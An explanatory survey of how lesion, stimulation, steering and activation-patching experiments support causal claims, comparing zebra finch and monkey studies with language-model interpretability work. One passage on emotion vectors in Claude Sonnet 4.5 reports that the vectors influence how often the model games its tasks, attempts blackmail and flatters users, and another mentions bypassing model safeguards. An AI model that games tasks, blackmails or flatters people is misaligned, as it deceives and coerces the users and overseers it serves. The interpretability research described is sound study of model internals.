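Silencing can also exaggerate a region's importance. In zebra finches, a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of learned song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol into Nif to silence it. The birds typically sang again within 20 minutes, but their song had degraded into something like the babble of young birds. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug leaking into HVC was not the cause.

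The researchers permanently lesioned Nif in other birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, without any practice in between, their songs were much the same as before. To see what had happened in the meantime, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped sharply and some of the songs were badly degraded. Spontaneous activity recovered over several hours, and the song was reliably back to normal by the second day.

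The most likely explanation is that HVC can produce the song by itself but is disrupted by the sudden loss of an input it normally receives. Otchy and colleagues call a region *permissive* if a behaviour requires its activity at the time but no essential information from it, and *instructive* if the region supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires and that is not available elsewhere.

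They saw the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined the timing, while rats with lesions there performed normally. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered this by accident. An injection had damaged part of one rat's motor cortex, so they destroyed that part completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

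Slonina and colleagues point out that recovery does not always mean a region was merely permissive, because another circuit may have taken over its function. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives an example from eye movements. Monkeys that permanently lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary difficulty moving their eyes, but losing both causes lasting deficits. Each area can evoke eye movements, and either seems able to compensate for the loss of the other.

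Song can recover even after damage inside HVC, which is essential for singing. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned to nearly their original form. For Nif, the permissive reading is supported by more than recovery alone. Song came back without practice after Nif lesions, and *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* found that briefly stimulating Nif's connections in HVC left the song intact.

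A trained network with fixed weights does not recover over days, but an ablation can still cause the kind of immediate damage seen in HVC. The ablation can give later layers an input far outside their usual range and so disrupt work that did not depend on the removed component's information.

### Selective parts that matter little

Experiments on artificial networks have produced results similar to those from LIP. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers and compared the damage with how selective each unit was for one class of image. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), they found that selectivity did not predict how much a unit contributed to performance on new images. The same paper describes a study by Zhou and colleagues, which measured accuracy class by class and found that a small number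 of units dominated the accuracy for particular classes. An average over all classes can hide such an effect.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared two attention heads in the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The two heads concentrated their attention to the same degree, but removing one had the largest effect of any head in the model, about five times the next largest, while removing the other had almost no effect.

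One reason for such results is that several components may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with units designed to perform logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, changing them by less than 0.001 nats. The experimenters then removed the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, which deleted the signal from every unit that carried it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

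A component can also have a real and specific effect without being necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". It studied sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that were each most active when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 on average when it was the right answer, from a typical value of 3.71, and had essentially no effect when another name was right. Yet removing fifteen of these features together left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

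The effects of single neurons may be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by how much removing them affected a model's reasoning, once on each half of the data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 90% of the groups, the effect of removing all 100 neurons together had the opposite sign to the sum of their individual effects.

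### Erasing a decoded property

Because information can be spread over many components, researchers sometimes remove a property from the activations instead of removing a part. Suppose that a linear probe reads the property along a direction d of length 1. Subtracting the activations' component in that direction gives

h′ = h − (h · d)d

and the probe can no longer tell the cases apart. A new probe may still succeed using another direction, so the experimenter trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance.

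Elazar and colleagues used this approach on language models in 2021. Hu and colleagues cite them for the finding that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the information is to the model's behaviour. Erasing a property tests Harding's second condition, use.

If predictions get worse after a property is erased, the cause may be the loss of a different property that shares the erased directions. It may also be the general damage done by removing many directions, whatever they encode. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions controls only for this general damage. If predictions do not get worse, the model may not use the property, or it may use a nonlinear encoding of it that survived the erasure.

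### Later layers that compensate

When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In GPT-2, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. When the name movers are removed, other heads copy the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that one of these backup heads' direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after researchers removed the main name movers, while a random head's stayed near zero.

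*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple approximation for the result:

change in the output ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 3 to the right answer's score and later components restore 2 when it is removed, ablation lowers the score by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it was in the intact model. The paper also found that training GPT-2 further on such sentences strengthened the repair for one name mover.

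A systematic study by Rushing and Nanda in 2024 concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, in proportion to its signal, and ablation merely takes the pressure off. A component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line in the dose λ:

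E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that does not depend on the earlier component, and γ measures how the later component responds to the earlier one. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the later component contributes −1 in the intact model, where λ = 1. Removing the signal (λ = 0) changes this to +1, and reversing it (λ = −1) gives +3. The later component follows the same rule in all three cases, although it looks as if it is compensating for the change.

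The response of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise abruptly. To tell the two apart, the experiment varied the dose given to the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, in four language models judging statements as true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these pushed against the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the same pattern.

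This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It does not show how common the pattern is, because the researchers picked components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Zero ablation can easily fall outside that range, so it may not show how strongly a component opposes the signal in normal operation.

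### More than one sufficient circuit

Researchers who have found the components a behaviour depends on often look for the smallest set that can produce it alone. That set may not be *the* mechanism. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) examined a published circuit that seemed especially safe to treat as the mechanism, in a computer simulation of a walking fly. The simulator has 4,604 neurons, with connections taken from a map of a real fly's nerve cord. The circuit keeps 148 of these neurons: the one the experimenter stimulates, all 144 motor neurons, and three in between, numbered 277, 617 and 1167.

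The team checked whether the motor neurons still produced a walking rhythm under 32 random settings of the simulator's parameters that the search had not used. With the 148 neurons, the rhythm score fell by 0.017 on average and the circuit worked under every setting. Removing any one of the three intermediate neurons lowered the score by 0.912, and the circuit never worked. Replacing one with its counterpart on the other side of the body failed just as badly.

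By the usual standards, the three neurons are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. But some of the searches found a different circuit of the same size, with neuron 86 in place of 1167. This circuit lowered the rhythm score by 0.078, so it counts as sufficient only if one accepts a drop that large. With a limit of 0.05, the published circuit was the only one of its size that passed. With a limit of 0.10, at least three different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons passed. The team could not check all of the roughly 15 billion ways to choose three intermediate neurons, so other circuits may pass even at the stricter limit.

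Neuron 1167 is therefore necessary only given the other 147 neurons and a strict standard. Neuron 86 is even harder to classify because the published circuit works without it, yet adding it reduces the average loss from 0.017 to 0.0004. An experimenter who sorted neurons into "necessary" and "unnecessary" would miss this contribution.

Mahdavi and colleagues also measure how removals combine. If D is the loss in performance, the interaction between two neurons is

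D(both removed) + D(neither removed) − D(first removed) − D(second removed)

For neurons 277 and 617 this is 0.912 + 0.017 − 0.912 − 0.912, or about −0.9, because losing either one already destroys the rhythm. Two parts that can compensate for each other's loss, like the monkey's frontal eye field and superior colliculus, give a positive value, and removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Jonas and Kording found 1,565 transistors that could be removed individually without harm, but these form about 1.2 million pairs, and removing any of those pairs might have stopped a game.

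The smallest circuit also depends on how the behaviour is defined. The team ran the search with two criteria for walking, one based on the average rhythm of the active motor neurons and the other on how many motor neurons had a rhythm. The best circuits it found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, which every circuit had to include, the two circuits contained 11 different neurons in total, and only three of these were in both. These results come from a simulator, and a real fly may differ.

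## Driving a component: stimulation and steering

Removing a component can hide its contribution, because other parts may compensate. In the opposite test, the experimenter activates the component artificially and checks whether the behaviour appears. If activating a unit makes a model write French, the activation is *sufficient* for French output, provided the rest of the network works normally. This does not show that the model relies on the unit whenever it writes French. The experimenter also has to distinguish a specific effect from general disruption, since a large enough change to almost any part of a network affects its behaviour.

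### Stimulating motion cells in monkeys

Salzman, Britten and Newsome published the classic stimulation experiment in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it along with the recordings and lesions that led up to it. More than 90% of the neurons in area MT respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction. The task was much like the one in the LIP experiments. Monkeys judged the direction of motion in a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and answered by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, a current of 10 microamps activated a small cluster of MT neurons while the dots were visible.

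The team expected the current to make monkeys report the cluster's preferred direction more often. Of 62 sites in three monkeys, 30 showed a statistically significant effect, and at 29 of these the shift was in the predicted direction. A current that merely disturbed the monkeys' judgement should have shifted their choices toward and away from the preferred direction equally often. If the sites were independent, the probability of at least 29 predicted shifts out of 30 would then be 31/2³⁰, or about 1 in 35 million. Shifts in either direction would have satisfied a vaguer prediction that stimulation would change the monkeys' choices somehow.

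The size of the effect is also informative, because the team measured it in units of the stimulus. Let F(c) be the probability that an unstimulated monkey chooses the preferred direction when c percent of the dots move that way (c is negative for the opposite direction). Stimulation shifted the whole curve:

P(preferred) ≈ F(c + δ)

In one experiment δ was 7.7 and in another 20.1, so the current acted like an extra 7.7% or 20.1% of the dots moving in the preferred direction. δ alone predicts the effect at every strength of motion, with stimulation changing many choices when the motion is weak and few when it is obvious. If the current had instead forced the monkey to look at one light on some trials, it would have changed choices even when the dots clearly moved the other way.

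The size of δ surprised Newsome and colleagues, who had not predicted it. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews a later experiment that came closer to predicting the size. Stimulating face-selective sites biased monkeys towards judging that a picture showed a face, and the strength of this bias depended on how selective the site was.

The preferred directions in MT varied widely from site to site, so a habit of looking one way could not explain the bias. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferences, biased the monkey in opposite directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the cells did not cover. Cicmil and Krug report that a stronger current, 80 microamps, eliminated the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task, perhaps because it spread to cells with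 other preferences. Someone who had used only this current would have found that stimulation affected performance but missed the link to direction.

Neurons that are well tuned to a feature do not always influence judgements of that feature. Some MT neurons distinguish small differences in depth well enough to account for a monkey's performance, but stimulating MT biased only coarse judgements of depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* tested stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys as they judged direction. In two of the monkeys, stimulation had the largest effects at sites tuned to direction but not depth, and little or no effect at sites tuned to both.

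### Confounds of stimulation with light

Electric current activates whatever cells are near the electrode. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers add a light-sensitive protein to one type of cell, often with a virus, and switch those cells on or off with light from an optical fibre. In *Optogenetics*, Bernard (2020) lists reasons why the resulting behaviour may not reflect what the cells normally do.

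The light may not have the intended effect on the cells. Strong activation can accidentally silence a cell by pushing it into a state in which it cannot fire. Silenced cells may all fire together when the light goes off. Effects also travel through the circuit and back to the stimulated cells. In one study, shining an activating light on some parvalbumin cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered their activity.

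The procedure can also affect behaviour in other ways. Light warms tissue and can alter gene expression, the virus and the added protein can change the cell, and inserting the fibre damages tissue. Researchers often house the animals alone to protect the equipment, and isolation stresses rodents. As a control, researchers can shine the same light into animals whose cells lack the protein. But Bernard points out that this control will miss a behaviour that requires both the activated cells and the light's side effects.

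Language models have no tissue to damage, but artificial activation, like ablation, can push later layers far outside their usual range.

### Steering a language model

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations at one layer, usually on every token:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original list of activations, d is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing d. One subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Others use the weights of a linear probe or a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

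A variant called clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it, the experimenter computes the autoencoder's reconstruction of h and sets aside the error. The experimenter then changes the feature's activation from f to α, recomputes the reconstruction and adds the error back. Everything except the change cancels out:

h′ = h + (α − f)d

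Clamping to a high value therefore pushes hardest where the feature was inactive.

A *dose-response curve* shows how the model's output changes as α varies. If a direction carries a concept, larger doses should bring more of it and negative doses less, until the model breaks down. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that promotes words for hair. A small dose had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw". A medium dose produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and a large one made the model repeat "hair" over and over. From the large dose alone, it would be hard to tell whether the feature introduces a topic or just forces out a word.

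A check for *side effects* measures what else changes. In AxBench, a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (u). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/u)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a response that constantly mentions the concept but doesn't address the question scores zero. Stronger steering steadily reduced instruction-following for every method. In the earlier layers, it eventually lowered the concept rating too.

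Adding a *random direction* of the same size shows how much any push would change the behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model called OLMo towards and away from content that the study labels "social", at six strengths. The two strongest doses changed the share of social outputs by these percentage points:

| Strength | Random direction | Towards "social" | Away from "social" | Towards, relative to random | Away, relative to random |
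|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Compared with the random direction, steering promotes social content more than it suppresses it. Without that comparison, it appears to do the opposite. But the study used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

Steering in a random direction can also produce the target behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models between Chinese and English. The language direction always worked better than random directions of the same size, but random directions also made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. Models may default to English when disturbed, so a switch to English is weaker evidence for a language direction than a switch to Chinese.

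*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) combined all three checks on a direction for analogies in a Gemma model. Adding the direction raised a score for analogies from 2.74 to 3.53, while random directions of equal size left the study's overall rating unchanged. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. When the direction was added on creative-writing prompts that did not invite analogies, the answers stayed fluent but grew from 49 to 57 tokens and contained more analogies. This supports the claim that the direction promotes analogies, but it also means that steering can add them where they don't help.

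Even passing all these checks supports only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that making a model refuse by changing its activations does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of steering comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They found a sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

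The result is more informative than a general breakdown in the output, because the topic that appeared matched the one that activated the feature. But the feature was driven far outside its normal range. The result therefore shows that the direction can bring the bridge into the output, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributes when someone merely mentions San Francisco. Dividing the effect by ten would not give that contribution, because later layers do not necessarily respond in proportion. The hair feature, for instance, had no visible effect when driven weakly.

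Arad and colleagues' output score has a similar limitation. To calculate it, they increase a feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature at that moment. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering in general as "controlled damage". To find out what a feature does in normal operation, researchers need to keep its activation within the range that real text produces.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

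One might expect the direction that best detects a concept to be the best for producing it. AxBench tested this for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. It scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and steering with the harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 2:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
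| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most correlated with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

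Part of the explanation may be that a probe's weights also serve to cancel noise, a point that Jørgensen and Hansen take from work on brain imaging. Suppose one neuron's activation is c + n, where c is the signal for the concept and n is unrelated noise, and a second neuron's activation is n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first:

(c + n) − n = c

A probe can assign weights of 1 and −1 to two neurons even when the concept changes only the first. Steering along those weights also lowers the second neuron's activity, which the concept never does. The difference in means avoids this problem because the noise averages out, leaving a direction that involves only the first neuron.

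A feature can also promote a concept without detecting it. The hair feature had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0, which means none of the tokens that most activated it were among the words it promotes. This makes sense for a feature that helps predict the next word, since it must be active before the word appears.

When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. A quick test on a neutral prompt can therefore identify features that will steer well on real instructions, though filtering does not make the discarded features any better at producing their concepts.

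Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels were another cause. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the dose for each feature. For several of the sites, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but usually less well than prompting. Selecting features without the output score made only a modest difference, so features that matched a topic in the input usually produced it too. The topics were fairly popular and had simple names, such as "baseball", so the result may not extend to more abstract concepts. Still, it suggests that part of the gap in AxBench came from the labels rather than the features.

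### Editing away from where a fact seems to be

Researchers often support a claim about where a network stores something by changing that part of the network and observing the expected effect. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 heads from which truthfulness was easiest to read. Steering these heads with differences in means made the answers more truthful and worked much better than steering random sets of 16 heads.

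They then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of retraining across all the heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched that result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads' earlier advantage seems to have come from the steering method.

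In the MT experiment, the monkeys received the same kind of current at every site, so the information about direction had to come from the stimulated cells. By contrast, an edit trained to produce truthful answers can supply the information itself and merely enter the network through the head. It may even work through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about facts. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the model GPT-J. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method adds noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the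 fact.

They also edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Tracing barely helped predict where these edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between recovery and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

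Part of the reason is that editing succeeded almost everywhere, with an average success rate above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and measures of success. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble tracing closely, tracing explained only a small part of the variation. None of this proves that tracing located the facts wrongly. An edit can override a fact at many different layers before the output, so its success cannot confirm where the fact was.

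### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes affected the results, but the main findings held without this step.

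Tests of the vectors went beyond emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" vector in late layers, although the user still sounded happy. The vectors also predicted the tone of the model's replies. Their activity just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity during it, while their activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.59.

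To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team asked the model to choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's score at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. The team then steered with 35 of the vectors on the words describing half of the activities, at a strength of half the typical size of the activations at those layers. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would then be chosen about 77% of the time when steered with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

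Across the 35 vectors, the correlation measured before steering predicted the change that steering caused (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors contain something that affects the model's stated preferences, because the earlier measurements predicted the direction of the effect, as in the monkey experiment, and here they also predicted its relative size.

The steering result is weaker evidence that each vector affects preferences through its own emotion. The largest source of variation among the 171 vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and it correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The vectors could therefore produce much of the same pattern if each carried a different amount of a single "good" or "bad" signal. A test to separate these two explanations would compare emotions that are equally unpleasant but should lead to different behaviour, such as fear and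 anger. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model games its tasks, attempts blackmail and flatters users, and behaviours like these could be used in such a test.

Steering might also change how the model interprets an activity. With the "hostile" vector added, the model might interpret "format data into tables" as part of something malicious and avoid it for that reason. The team could not rule this out from the Elo scores alone, so it also examined how steering affected the model's understanding of the options.

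The team favours a further possibility, that the vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage and not a lasting state of the assistant. They trained a separate probe to find a lasting emotional state, and it identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data, and did not claim to have found a lasting state.

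## Swapping a component's state between inputs

Steering can show that more of an activation brings more of a concept, but some claims about components are more exact. If a component holds a particular quantity, giving it the value it had on another input should produce one specific answer. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on a source input, stores the component's activation, and inserts it while the network runs on a second input. This is activation patching, the method that changed the vision transformer's count of objects. It is called an interchange intervention when it is used to test whether a component plays the part of a named variable in a proposed algorithm.

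### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that a certain component holds the sum of a and b, and that later layers add c. If this is right, the component holds 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and it holds 9 on (4, 5, 6). If we then insert its state from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the network must output 9 + 3 = 12.

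A component that was merely involved in addition would have no reason to produce 12. But 12 doesn't settle the matter, because each number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart. A component that held a + c would also give 12. A less regular source, such as (4, 7, 20), separates the possibilities:

| What the component holds | Answer with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with the state from (4, 7, 20) |
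|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 23 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 26 |
| b + c | 12 | 28 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 31 |

The proposal also implies that some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The first two numbers add up to 3 in both (2, 1, 9) and (1, 2, 3), so inserting the component's state from (2, 1, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) must leave the answer at 6. If the answer changes, the component carries something besides the sum. A component that kept a and b separately, for later layers to add, would give the same results in all of these tests. To distinguish the two possibilities, an experimenter would have to swap parts of the component's state.

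Swapping the component's state tests what the component contains, because each hypothesis about its content predicts a different number. Removing the component could show only that the answer gets worse. The swap also uses an activation that the component produces on some input, unlike zero or ten times the recorded maximum, although the rest of the network may never have received that activation in this context.

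### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Geiger and colleagues state it using two translations. One, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

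τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In the example, inserting the network's state from (4, 5, 6) corresponds to setting the algorithm's sum to 9, and both must then output 12.

A variable may correspond to several neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small hand-built network that judges whether two pairs match in being "same" or "different". For the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, two units compute

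h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the two inputs in the first pair are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. The variable "the first pair is the same" is therefore true exactly when h₁ = h₂. Neither unit alone determines its value, since h₁ is also 0 when only x₂ is 1, so an experimenter has to swap both units together.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

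accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (swaps tested)

Guessing would score 50% on a task with two equally common answers. A score of 100% means that the algorithm predicted the network's answer after every swap in the test, though it might still be wrong about swaps that weren't tested.

In trained networks, a variable often has no neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs in which no group of neurons acted as a variable. After researchers rotated the layer's activation space, some of the new directions did. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by training. At each step it rotates the activations from both runs, replaces the first few coordinates of one with those of the other, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. Training changes only the rotation, and favors rotations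 that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

This search can find variables that aren't visible in single neurons. But it selects directions because swapping along them gives the right answers, so a good score may reflect what the intervention can make the network do rather than what the network normally does.

### A swap that takes the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 on inputs with a concept and −1 on inputs without it, but it is *disconnected* from the output because nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary input.

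An input without the concept has the activations (−1, 0), and one with the concept has (1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output, because nothing reads it. Swapping the second alone has no effect either, because it is 0 in both. Now swap along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for swapping along a direction is

patched = original + (source · d − original · d) d

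The source's value along d is 1/√2 and the original's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying this by d gives (1, 1), so

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Swapping the state along the diagonal direction activates the second coordinate, which changes the output even though this coordinate is the same for both inputs. The first coordinate does differ between the inputs, but it has no effect on the output. On ordinary inputs, then, no information about the concept reaches the output through the diagonal direction, even though the swap makes it look as if that direction carries the concept.

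Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name mover heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. At least three quarters of its hidden activation dimensions are disconnected, because a weight matrix maps the 3,072 hidden activations to only 768 outputs.

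They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Then they swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the repeated name. The middle column gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

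| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

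The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction kept its effect in both comparisons. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with around 0.03 expected for random directions. Alignment search can therefore find both real and spurious variables.

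Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from those in training. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so these directions do not depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

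They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They also showed that intervening along such a direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

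### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". In their view, the directions reflect how the network represents information, and a good method should find them. Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, which can include disconnected ones.

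Their main technical argument concerns a network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Swapping from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal of the first two units gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, even though the third unit doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the real carrier and the diagonal as the illusion.

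Wu and colleagues apply the test to the genuine carrier, the direction (0, 0, 1), by removing its disconnected part. The direction is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to wrongly reject the genuine carrier.

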